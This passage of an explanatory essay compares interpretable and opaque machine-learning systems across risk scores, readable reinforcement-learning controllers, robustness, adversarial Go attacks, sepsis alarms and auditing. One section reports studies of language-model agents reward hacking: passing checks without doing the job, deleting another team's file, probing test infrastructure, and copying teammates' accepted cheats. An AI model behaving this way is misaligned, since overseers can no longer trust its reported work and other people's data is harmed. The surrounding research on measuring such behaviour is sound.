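If λ is 0.01, the list gains a rule only if that rule removes at least one error per hundred cases. Older methods add conditions one at a time, and Rudin says they might use 200 when five would be enough. Rounding a model's weights to whole points, for example to make a ward score, also tends to reduce its accuracy. Poor search methods can therefore make interpretable models look worse than they need to be.

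### Three rules against COMPAS

On records from Broward County, Florida, CORELS found this list in under a minute:

- If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

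Rudin reports that the list is as accurate as COMPAS, with similar rates of false alarms and missed arrests. COMPAS requires more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% of forms that record only age, sex and prior offences. Many of these mistakes won't change the score, but some will, and a test on clean data would not reveal the resulting errors.

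Experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, so the comparison doesn't show that three rules can match a deep network. Rudin thinks COMPAS would count as interpretable if its owner published it. Other studies she cites provide better evidence, since they found that standard and interpretable machine-learning methods predicted reoffending about equally well. But this result may not generalize beyond reoffending. If a few facts about a person contain most of the information that can predict whether they will reoffend, a complex model can't improve much on a simple one.

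### Images and open-ended diagnosis

Rudin's argument is weaker for images, because a single pixel means nothing. She accepts that deep learning has brought large gains there, but thinks designers can build some interpretability into the network. Her example is a network that identifies birds. During training, it picks out typical parts of the training photographs, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. It then compares parts of each new photograph with these prototypes and adds up the weighted similarities to identify the bird.

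Such networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary ones they came from. A user can see which comparisons the network actually used in its last step to reach an answer. But the network also learns how to measure similarity, and those earlier steps are opaque, so a person can't easily tell why it treats two patches of feathers as alike.

Diagnosis through questions and tests is even harder to reduce to a table. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) reports a study in *Science* that compared generalist physicians with MAI-DxO, a system that runs on large language models. In simulated cases, both asked questions and ordered tests before naming a disease. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, against 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and the physicians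 47%.

A points score is a poor fit for this job because its designers must choose the inputs and possible answers in advance. The task is therefore a good example of one that favours an opaque system. But the study compared MAI-DxO with physicians, not with an interpretable program, so it doesn't measure how much worse an interpretable program would perform, if at all. Simulated cases also can't show how real patients would fare, and a generalist would often refer a very hard case to a specialist.

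### Copying a network into a tree

In control, a model's mistakes change the situations it faces next, a difficulty that Rudin's argument doesn't cover. A risk score that misjudges one patient doesn't change the next patient, but a controller that tilts an aircraft too far must then deal with that tilt, and its training data may contain nothing similar. A decision tree that copies 99% of a network's actions can still crash the aircraft if the other 1% come at critical moments.

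Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) designed an algorithm called VIPER for this problem in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. They mainly wanted policies that are easier to check mathematically, but a small tree is also easier to read. VIPER uses a trained network as a teacher:

1. The network controls the system while a program records each state and the network's action.
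2. A standard supervised algorithm fits a tree to these records.
3. The tree takes control. The program records the states it reaches and asks the network what it would have done in each.
4. The program adds these answers to the records and fits a new tree. After many rounds, it keeps the tree that performs best.

VIPER also makes the tree concentrate on states where a mistake is expensive. It samples each state *s* for training in proportion to a weight:

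$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

*V*(*s*) is the total expected reward from that state onwards when the network chooses the actions, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total if it takes action *a* first. The weight is therefore the expected reward lost by taking the worst available action. Suppose an infusion pump's best action for a stable patient has a value of 10 and its worst has a value of 9.5. For a patient whose blood pressure is collapsing, the values are 10 and 2. The second state has a weight of 8 instead of 0.5, so it enters the training sample 16 times as often.

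In the video game Pong, VIPER achieved a perfect score with a tree of 769 nodes (questions or final actions). The same kind of copying without the weights needed 7,967 nodes. Later work found a smaller advantage. According to *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), simply copying the network's actions does about as well as VIPER when the tree has to be small. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best possible balance of size and performance.

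### Training a readable policy directly

*Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) warns that a tree trained to copy a network will perform poorly if it can't approximate the network well. A different strategy might suit a tree better, and training the tree on reward could find it. But deep RL usually improves a policy by making small changes to its parameters, and the yes-or-no questions in a tree don't change gradually.

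Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019) got round this in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* by training soft trees. Each question in a soft tree combines several weighted inputs, and the tree follows both branches to different degrees. After training, they made the tree readable by keeping only the most heavily weighted input in each question and one action at each end point. They also fitted an ordinary tree to the actions of the best model for each task. The table gives average rewards, where higher is better.

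| Task | Neural network | Soft tree | Readable version | Ordinary copied tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 500 | 500 | 499.5 | 66.3 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 87.7 | 97.9 | −88.0 | −280.9 |
| Tracking wildfires with drones | −86.7 | −32.0 | −36.4 | −67.9 |
| Fighting a StarCraft II skirmish | 6.6 | 6.6 | 4.2 | −3.0 |

The soft tree matched or beat the network on every task, but soft trees are hard to follow. The readable version kept nearly all of the reward on two tasks but failed badly at landing. Reducing a mixture of height, speed and angle to one input can discard information that the landing depends on. The readable wildfire tree did better than the network partly because the task was simple. The simulated fires always spread north-west, so the tree never used the commands to fly south or east.

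Silva and colleagues also tested readability with 15 people. Participants received a readable tree, a rule list and a simplified network for the pole-balancing task, and predicted what each model would do in five situations. They rated the tree and the list as easier to use and finished faster with them. They consistently said they would have given up on the full network. This is good evidence that people prefer small trees, but it comes from few people and one easy task. Ratings and speed also don't show whether users would notice a bad recommendation.

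Newer methods such as SYMPOL avoid the damaging conversion by training the hard tree directly on reward. *Information Templates* (2025) compares SYMPOL with its own tree policies, which choose what information to collect before making a prediction. Its policies earned more reward than SYMPOL's at similar sizes. Results for readable policies therefore depend heavily on the training method, as they do for rule lists.

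For smooth movements, a formula often works better than a tree. If a controller should push right whenever angle plus speed is above zero, the rule fits in one line as a formula, but a tree that tests one input at a time must approximate the diagonal boundary with many small steps. Short formulas are already common in industrial plants. A 2002 survey of more than 11,000 controllers in refineries, chemical works and paper mills found that 97% used a standard three-term formula, which reacts to the current error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change.

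Hein, Limmer and Runkler (2020) searched for new formulas in *Interpretable Control by Reinforcement Learning*. Their program learned a model of the cart and pole from 10,000 recorded steps and tested candidate formulas on it. The program then bred the best candidates by swapping parts between them. One result was

$$\text{force} = 6.98\,\theta + 2\,\dot{\theta} + x + 0.94\,\dot{x}$$

where θ is the pole's angle, *x* is the cart's position, and a dot means speed. On the real benchmark, the formulas had an average penalty of 2.71, against 2.83 for the best neural policy and about 3.0 for two classical controllers. Lower is better. A more flexible method, which planned each action afresh, had by far the lowest penalty on the learned model, 1.25, but 4.20 on the benchmark. It had probably exploited errors in the model. A simple form can therefore improve performance by leaving less room to exploit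 such errors.

Language models can also write readable controllers. In *Synthesizing Interpretable Control Policies through Large Language Model Guided Search*, Bosio and Mueller (2024) had a language model write about 10,000 short Python programs per run, scored them in a simulator, and gave the best ones back to the model to improve. The task was to swing a pendulum upright with a motor too weak to lift it directly. The best program applies full force in the direction of motion until the pendulum is nearly upright, then balances it with a two-term formula. This controller is a few lines long and can be read even though the language model that wrote it is opaque.

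### Where the gap remains

A readable policy can match a network on small tasks, but this is harder with walking robots. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026) compares ten trained networks with trees that copied them, each with up to 1,024 leaves, or end points. Most trees did nearly as well as the networks they copied, but two did much worse. The table compares some of these results with VIPER's.

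| Task | Study | Network's reward | Tree's reward | Tree size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama | 200 | 200 | 3 nodes |
| Pong | Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama | 21 | 21 | 769 nodes |
| Half-cheetah robot | Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama | 4,189 | 4,014 | 9,757 nodes |
| Swimming robot | Ringer and Tokic | 355 | 355 | Up to 1,024 leaves |
| Spacecraft landing | Ringer and Tokic | 262 | 236 | Up to 1,024 leaves |
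| Half-cheetah robot | Ringer and Tokic | 8,898 | 5,023 | Up to 1,024 leaves |
| Two-legged walker | Ringer and Tokic | 3,917 | 1,815 | Up to 1,024 leaves |

On the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the 2026 tree scored higher than the 2018 network but lower than the 2026 network, though the 2018 and 2026 versions of the task may differ. VIPER's tree came within about 4% of its teacher by using nearly 4,900 leaves, far too many to read. Ringer and Tokic likewise suspect that their limit of 1,024 leaves limited the performance of the robot trees. The walker tree performed worse than the network on average and much less consistently, with a standard deviation in rewards of 1,061 compared with 401.

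Ringer and Tokic then tried to shrink the trees with a program that removes the branches a policy visits least and keeps each cut only if the average reward stays high enough. On the landing task, a tree with 32 leaves earned 206, or 78% of the network's reward. That is far better than the −88 that Silva and colleagues' readable tree earned, although the two versions of the task had different engine controls. But some trees with about 120 leaves scored only around 140, so the 32-leaf result may be partly due to luck.

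This way of pruning is dangerous in high-stakes work because it can remove the instructions for a rare emergency. The branch for that emergency gets few visits, and if the emergency never occurs in the test runs, removing the branch doesn't lower the measured reward. The shorter tree then appears to perform just as well and is easier to read.

A tree can also look good because the network it imitates is poor. In *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020) trained a network to drive an underpowered car up a hill. A tree with 165 splits matched the network's performance with 330 parameters instead of 1,419. But the network needed about 154 steps to reach the top, while Ringer and Tokic's needed about 101. The spacecraft network that Silva and colleagues used was also weak. It scored 87.7, while later networks exceeded 260.

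Even a small decision tree may be unreadable when its inputs come from images. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, Qian, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built trees for the video game Ms. Pac-Man. A neural network first condensed the screen into 16 numbers, and the first test in one tree was whether "Feature 12" was at most 14,173.283. That test is easy to follow, but Feature 12 has no obvious meaning.

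Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) also use 16 network-made features in *ReShap*, and report that their readable policies remain competitive with the original networks. Some matches are unimpressive, however, because one of their Ms. Pac-Man networks took the same action throughout the recorded games, which a tree with a single leaf can copy perfectly. For VIPER's Pong tree, the researchers avoided nameless features by replacing the screen with quantities such as the ball's position and speed. Many hospital monitors and industrial sensors already supply such measurements, so a readable controller has a better chance there than in a task that starts from a camera.

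Rudin proposes that organisations introducing an opaque model should have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. For a controller, the report would also need to give the size of the interpretable policy, how much its results vary, and how strong the network it is compared with is. Otherwise a developer could make either kind of system look better by comparing it with a weak alternative.

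## How predictable is each kind of system when conditions change?

A system with an excellent average test score can still behave unexpectedly when the patients, weather or opponents differ from those its developer had in mind. Researchers have studied several ways this happens in systems trained by reinforcement learning. Supervised models are less likely to behave bizarrely because they only make predictions, but those predictions can also be badly wrong.

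### Rewards and goals that don't match the aim

A developer who can't write down everything that matters has to reward something simpler. In *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), Clark and Amodei, then at OpenAI, describe a program they trained to play a boat-racing video game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and they assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. Instead, the program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, catching fire and ramming other boats. It didn't finish the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players.

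Aurora is a deep network that controls how fast a computer sends data over the internet, and it was trained with penalties for delays and lost data. Carmel and Katz (2023), in *On Reducing Undesirable Behavior in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, note that Aurora generally works very well but sometimes makes an obvious mistake by slowing down when there is hardly any delay or loss, which is when it should speed up. A network can earn nearly all of the total reward and still mishandle a situation that is rare or barely affects that total.

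Carmel and Katz asked experts to label recorded actions as good or bad, fitted a decision tree to these labels, and retrained the network with a lower reward whenever the tree classified an action as bad. Bad actions became much less frequent in all three case studies, and performance fell slightly in only one. But the method depends on someone having noticed the fault.

A controller trained with a correct reward can still learn the wrong goal, a problem researchers call goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment with a video game in which a character jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earned a reward, and during training the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it, the character often ran straight past it to the right-hand end, still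 dodging the obstacles skilfully.

On the training levels, "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward, so more training on those levels can't teach the agent which goal is intended. Placing the coin at random in as few as 2% of the levels made the failure less common. This is an easy change, but the developer has to think of moving the coin first.

### Training the same network twice

Deep RL can also give different results when a developer changes only the random seed, the number that determines a network's starting weights and the random choices made in training. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters*, trained a simulated half-cheetah ten times with different seeds and averaged the runs in two groups of five. The groups differed so much that someone using a statistical test would have concluded they came from two different algorithms.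 There are 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, so this split may be extreme. But researchers often reported five runs or fewer, so lucky seeds could make a method look better than it was.

Differences between training runs matter less once a system is frozen, because a hospital installs one network, and that network behaves the same way however the other runs turned out. But a developer who repeats the training exactly to produce the next version may get a different policy, and so can't assume that the old test results apply.

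A points score has an advantage because logistic regression, the usual fitting method, gives the same weights each time it runs on the same data, while a deep supervised network's weights vary with the random seed. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained image classifiers that differed only in their seeds. The classifiers did almost equally well on ordinary test photographs, but their results varied much more on photographs that the researchers had degraded. Some of this variation therefore comes from using a deep network at all. RL adds to it, because random early actions affect which situations the agent later learns from.

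### Opponents who look for weaknesses

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a deliberate attempt to make a system fail, which most tests do not include. The target was KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go, which had learned by playing against itself. The researchers trained another program, the adversary, by having it play repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position to see what KataGo would do, but had no access to the network's weights.

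The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. This worked well only when KataGo used little or no search to choose its moves. The researchers blocked this attack with a hand-written rule and trained a new adversary. The new one got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured it, a threat that KataGo failed to detect. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and training it took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Even when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, the adversary won 72% of games.

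The adversarial program loses to amateur Go players, but human experts learned its strategy and used it, without a computer's help, to beat KataGo and other superhuman Go programs.

KataGo's developer responded by adding ring positions to its training, and the updated program learned to beat the original adversary. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others. For the second defence, they trained an adversary and a defender in turn for nine rounds. For the third, they built a new Go program around a transformer, a different network design, in case the old design had caused the blind spot. They then attacked each defended program with an adversary trained against it. The table gives the results when the defender used 65,536 search steps per move.

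| Defence | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| Extra training on ring positions | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Transformer network | 78% |

All three adversaries used variations on the ring. These look similar to a person who knows the trick and are no harder to stop. The defended programs handled the versions they had seen in training but missed new ones. Another adversary found a different weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason.

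The defences made attacks harder. One adversary beat the program from the nine-round defence in 81% of games at 512 search steps, but in only 4% at 4,096. Defending against known attacks also took little compute, but finding a new attack usually took only a fraction of the compute used to train the defender.

An opponent can beat a readable rule without training a model. If smugglers learn that customs officers search only travellers from three countries, they can travel from a fourth. But the officers can also read the rule, so they may find the gap first. KataGo's developer had no readable rule to check, so had no chance to find its weakness until somebody built an adversary.

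### Deep RL in cyber defence

In cyber defence, opponents adapt and networks keep changing, and researchers hope that RL agents can respond to intrusions faster than people can. In *SoK*, a review from February 2026, McFadden, Foley and colleagues examined how carefully the field tests its systems. They started with 1,603 papers, kept those that appeared in leading venues or attracted more than ten citations a year, and then selected the 66 that applied deep RL directly to a security problem.

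Two reviewers checked every paper for 11 pitfalls. They agreed on 81.5% of their initial judgements and settled the rest by discussion, choosing the milder judgement when the evidence was unclear.

| Pitfall | Clear cases | Partial cases |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence that training had settled on a stable policy | 28 | 19 |
| Training settings missing | 21 | 24 |
| No analysis of differences between training runs | 38 | 6 |
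| Hidden information ignored | 20 | 20 |
| Task not fully specified | 4 | 35 |
| Changes over time ignored | 23 | 13 |
| Gains possibly due to the set-up instead of the learned policy | 15 | 18 |
| No good case for using deep RL | 8 | 21 |
| Test environment too simple | 12 | 15 |
| Task modelled wrongly | 17 | 6 |
| Assumptions that fail in practice | 10 | 9 |

Every paper that McFadden and colleagues reviewed had at least two pitfalls, and the average was 5.8. That average counts partial cases in full. Clear cases alone average about three per paper. Research on supervised models has similar problems. An earlier review, which McFadden and colleagues cite, found at least three of ten pitfalls in each of 30 security papers that used supervised learning. The two reviews used different lists of pitfalls, so we can't tell from their counts which field is more careful.

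The reviewers also ran experiments, because a detail missing from a paper doesn't prove that the agent would fail. One set used MiniCAGE, a simulated company network of 13 computers in which a defending agent tries to keep an attacker away from a critical server. The best possible score is zero, and scores fall as the attacker does damage.

The simulator normally lets the defender move first in each round. Agents trained this way scored −17.2 on average, but −72.7 when the attacker moved first. Agents trained with the attacker moving first dropped only from −15.8 to −21.0 when the defender moved first. Real attackers don't take turns, so a programmer's arbitrary choice of move order could determine whether the defence works.

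The reviewers then varied the attacker. One type heads straight for the critical server, while the other tries to take over the whole network on the way.

| Defender trained against | Score against the direct attacker | Score against the roaming attacker | Score against a mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attacker | −19.0 | −104.1 | −61.4 |
| Roaming attacker | −79.0 | −61.0 | −70.2 |
| Mix of both | −40.2 | −79.2 | −60.2 |

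McFadden and colleagues recommend training against varied attackers, and their mixed training avoided the worst result in the table. But against the mix of attackers, its lead over training on the direct attacker was well within the margin of error, and against each attacker alone, it did worse than training on only that attacker. Both attackers follow fixed strategies, so the experiment didn't test an attacker that studies the defender, as KataGo's adversaries did.

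### Cheating by frozen agents

The most widely used systems trained partly with reinforcement learning are now large language models that work as agents, for example by writing and running software. If an agent's weights are frozen and it behaves well in a test but badly in deployment, the cause must be chance or a difference between the two situations.

A common failure is reward hacking, in which an agent passes a check without properly doing the job. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often 20 models do this on ordinary tasks. It reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario, in which an agent had to free space in a storage area shared by several teams and deleted a large file that another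 team was still using. The table combines figures from both sources.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
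| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, so knowing that a model was trained with RL helps little in predicting how often it will cheat. Small differences between rates are less reliable, as Faisal's confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

A low rate of cheating under one set of conditions may also not carry over to others. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. The effect persisted on a new problem with no teammates' work to look at, where 70% of the agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. The agents' input had changed without any retraining,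 and a company that tests agents singly and then deploys them in teams would change it in the same way.

Instructions can also change how often models cheat. In *Every Model Cheats*, a study from the security company Dreadnode, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models a set of hacking exercises. Stricter instructions cut the overall rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% but increased it in four of the models. Under the strict instructions, the agents that still cheated searched the web for answers less often and probed the test's infrastructure more. A developer who monitored only web searches would have overestimated the improvement.

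### A sepsis alarm in a new hospital

Supervised models also need testing where people will use them. Epic, whose record-keeping software runs in many American hospitals, made a well-known model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic fitted the model to about 405,000 patient encounters from three health systems, using a form of logistic regression, so it is mathematically similar to a points score. But Epic kept the details private, and hospitals adopted the model with little independent evidence of its performance.

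*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports how a model developed by Epic performed across 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. Given one patient who developed sepsis and one who did not, the model gave the higher score to the patient with sepsis 63% of the time, where guessing would achieve 50%. Epic had reported 76% to 83%. At the threshold the hospital used, the model raised an alarm in 18% of stays and still missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

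Epic objected that hospitals should tune the model before using it. Choosing another threshold would change the balance between missed cases and false alarms, but not the 63%, which depends only on how the model ranks patients. Part of the gap may come from how each side defined sepsis and its onset. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) later found that the model's predictions were little better than guesses when made before doctors had ordered a blood culture. Much of the model's apparent skill may have come from signs that a doctor already suspected an infection.

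The model's behaviour changed again when COVID-19 arrived. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted its alerts at 24 hospitals and found that the daily total rose by 43% in the weeks after the first cases, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Staff would almost certainly notice an increase like this, but it is more dangerous when a model issues too few alerts, because a missed case looks the same on the screen as a healthy patient.

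A change of units is enough to cause such a silent failure. Suppose a score adds points when creatinine, a sign of kidney trouble, is above 2 milligrams per decilitre, and the laboratory switches to micromoles per litre. A normal result of 1 becomes 88, so every patient now gets the points. The software reports no error because 88 is a valid number. If the score shows its points, a nurse may notice that every patient on the ward is getting points for kidney trouble, whereas an opaque model would show only a higher risk.

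Deep supervised networks can also learn something like the "go right" rule. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on X-rays from two hospital systems. It ranked a pneumonia case above a healthy one 93% of the time on new X-rays from the same systems, but only 82% of the time on X-rays from a third. Pneumonia was far more common at one of the training systems than at the other, and the researchers showed that a network could almost always identify which system an X-ray came from. Recognising the hospital system therefore helped to predict pneumonia at the two training systems, but not at the third.

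After conditions change, people can still work out what a fixed, interpretable model will output for an unfamiliar patient. But a model's simplicity doesn't make its output correct, as Epic's model showed.

### Predictions that change what they predict

When people act on a supervised model's prediction, they can change the outcome, and the next round of labels reflects what they did. But the model is trained as if labels were facts that did not depend on its predictions.

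Suppose a hospital treats 200 patients with brain injuries. With full treatment, 60 of the 100 patients in group X would die, and 20 of the 100 in group Y. A model learns these rates correctly. Doctors then decide to withdraw treatment from anyone whose predicted risk of death is above 50%, and all 100 patients in group X die, 40 more than with full treatment. The usual measure of such a model is how often it gives a patient who died a higher risk than one who survived, counting ties as half. By this measure, the model improves from about 71% before the policy to about 92% after it.

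*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows when this can happen. It also shows that a model whose probabilities are equally accurate before and after a hospital starts using it has not changed anyone's outcome, so it is useless for decisions. Hospitals that rely on ordinary monitoring can therefore approve a harmful model and doubt a helpful one. For example, if a sepsis alarm leads to prompt treatment that prevents sepsis, the records will show a false alarm.

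Treatment can distort the original training data as well. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, describe models that learned to predict a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who had asthma. Doctors had been sending these patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care lowered their death rate. If a hospital had sent them home because of their low predicted risk, they would have lost the care that kept their risk low.

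In policing, as in fraud detection, a prediction can also determine what data people collect. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but past records show 11 offences in the first and 10 in the second. A program sends the only patrol to the district with more recorded offences, and the patrol finds an offence every second day. After 100 days, the records show 61 offences in the first district and 10 in the second. This appears to confirm the program's prediction, even though the districts have equal crime.

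A less crude program would divide patrols among districts in proportion to the records. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018) showed that if such a program learns only from offences that patrols discover, it eventually sends nearly all patrols to the district with the most crime, even if the difference is slight. Ensign and colleagues propose giving less weight to discoveries in heavily patrolled districts, much as the Greek border study divided infections by the share of travellers tested.

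In *To Predict and Serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) applied a published policing algorithm to drug-crime records from Oakland, California. The algorithm would have sent police to Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although survey data suggested that the two groups used drugs at similar rates. This was a simulation, so it can't show what officers would have done. But the algorithm reproduced the pattern in the records without a reward or a deep network. The feedback came from people acting on its predictions and then refitting it to the results.

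### What learning in use adds

All the systems so far were frozen while somebody tested them. One that keeps learning can also lose abilities it had when it passed.

Suppose a cooling controller multiplies the load on a building by a weight, *w*. In summer the right weight is 3 and in winter it is 1. Each day, the controller moves *w* a tenth of the way towards the value that would have been right that day. After *n* winter days,

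$$w_n = 1 + 2 \times 0.9^{n}$$

After 30 days, *w* is about 1.08. On the first hot day, the controller supplies 36% of the cooling the building needs, although it handled the same weather last summer.

A deep network has room to store both rules, but it can still lose one. Training on winter data changes whatever weights it can to reduce the current errors, including weights that the summer rule depends on. *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* (McCloskey and Cohen, 1989) describes this effect in a small network that learned to add one to a number, then lost the ability while learning to add two. The standard remedy is to keep mixing old data into the training. Tseng and colleagues think this is why their Go defenders could still beat adversaries from earlier rounds. The drawback, as with the hospital bed forecasts, is that the network adapts more slowly when conditions really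 have changed.

Outsiders can also change a system that learns while in use. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) demonstrated one way to do this. An attacker sends junk messages full of ordinary words. The user marks them as spam, so the filter learns to associate those words with spam and starts blocking genuine messages. The attacker needed to supply only 1% of the training messages to make the filter useless. Checking the labels wouldn't have caught the attack, because they were all accurate. Feedback can also mislead a system without an attacker, for instance when the system learns from operators' mistaken overrides.

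A frozen system has the opposite weakness, since an attacker can study it for months knowing it won't change. KataGo's adversaries relied on this. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a defender that updates while the attacker is still learning might do better, though nobody has yet shown this in Go.

Online learning also makes test results out of date. If a system completes 3,000 independent test runs without a failure, its developer can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 0.1% in similar conditions, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. If the system then updates itself, that result applies only to the old version. A small update probably preserves most of what the tests established, but the developer can no longer be as confident in the 0.1% limit. Hospitals that retrain a points score every month have the same problem less often, and they can compare the old and new weights on one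 sheet of paper.

### Unpredictable and untested behaviour

Anyone with a copy of a frozen deep network can run it on a given input and see what it does, so it is mostly wrong to call such a network unpredictable by nature, as people often do. Its surprises come from inputs that nobody has tried.

Some of these tests would have taken little work. Moving the coin or swapping the order of moves in MiniCAGE takes a few lines of code. Michigan's researchers evaluated Epic's model using only existing records, and any hospital could have done the same before using it. Hand-written software, such as the Patriot missile system's, has also failed for lack of suitable tests.

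KataGo's weakness was much harder to find. Go has around 10¹⁷² possible positions, so testers can check only a tiny fraction of them, and self-play missed the ring because KataGo never faced an opponent that was trying to create it. Random testing wouldn't have helped much, because a failure that occurs once in a billion ordinary games will almost never appear in a million, even if an adversary that knows how to reach it can produce it in nearly every game. The 0.1% bound above has the same limitation, since it holds only if the system faces the same mix of situations in use as in testing.

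Testing can't establish what a system will do after it learns from data that don't exist yet. Two copies of an online learner can pass identical tests, go to different hospitals, and within days give different advice for the same patient. A developer can limit how far the parameters move, but can't predict what values they will reach without knowing which patients will arrive. Freezing the copies removes that uncertainty about the policy, though future patients remain just as hard to predict.

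## Can an auditor check the system beforehand and reconstruct its decisions afterwards?

A frozen supervised model is the easiest kind of system to audit, because it does not change during the test and its predictions can be checked against past cases. The auditor needs held-out labels, which are the correct answers for cases the developer did not use in training. If the model predicts which ward patients will get worse, the auditor can run it on last year's patients and count the missed cases and false alarms without anyone having to act on the predictions.

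### Auditing a frozen supervised model

Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, describe a sepsis alarm that researchers at a 255-bed community hospital built by fitting a logistic regression with six clinical variables to 10,792 hospital stays. The researchers checked it on a separate group of patients before using it live. Many developers do less checking than this, and Nguyen and colleagues cite a review of 21 studies of AI in cardiovascular intensive care, about three quarters of which included no test on outside data.

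The auditor should also check calibration, which means that the predicted risks match how often the outcome occurs. Among patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20% should get worse. But errors in different groups can cancel out. Suppose the model predicts a 20% risk for 1,000 patients and 200 of them get worse. If 50 of the 200 come from the 500 younger patients and 150 from the 500 older ones, the true risks are 10% and 30%, so the model overestimates the risk for younger patients and underestimates it for older ones.

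Finding such errors takes many cases. If a model catches 80% of 340 sepsis cases, the 95% margin of error is about 4 percentage points. For a subgroup with 34 of those cases, it is about 13 points, so a small hospital may be unable to tell whether the model works equally well for all patient groups.

Some errors show up only when somebody reads the model. Held-out records would have supported the low risk that pneumonia models gave asthma patients, because the asthma patients in those records had also received intensive care. A doctor who reads the model can see that asthma lowers the predicted risk and ask why.

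To reconstruct a decision, an investigator needs the model version, threshold and inputs as they were at the time. Staff often correct or add to patient records later, so running the model on the current record may not reproduce the original alarm.

### Outcomes that nobody saw

An auditor can't test a treatment policy in the same way, because the records show only what followed the treatment the doctor chose. If a patient died after a low dose, nobody knows whether the high dose a new policy recommends would have saved them.

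Comparing patients who received different treatments can be badly misleading, because doctors treat sicker patients more. Here is an invented example.

| Patients | Treatment | Number | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Drug | 80 | 32 |
| Severe | None | 20 | 12 |
| Mild | Drug | 20 | 1 |
| Mild | None | 80 | 8 |

The drug lowers the death rate from 60% to 40% in severe cases and from 10% to 5% in mild ones. But 33 of the 100 treated patients died, compared with 20 of the 100 untreated. If the records leave out severity, a policy of treating nobody appears to have a death rate of 20%, below the doctors' 26.5%, although its real death rate would be 35%.

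This problem is called confounding. *Trajectory Inspection* (2020) reports that "never treat" policies have scored well in sepsis studies for similar reasons. An auditor can correct for severity if the records include it. But Matsson's *Interpretable Machine Learning for Modeling, Evaluating, and Refining Clinical Decision-Making* (2025) points out that no statistical test can show that the records include everything that influenced the doctors.

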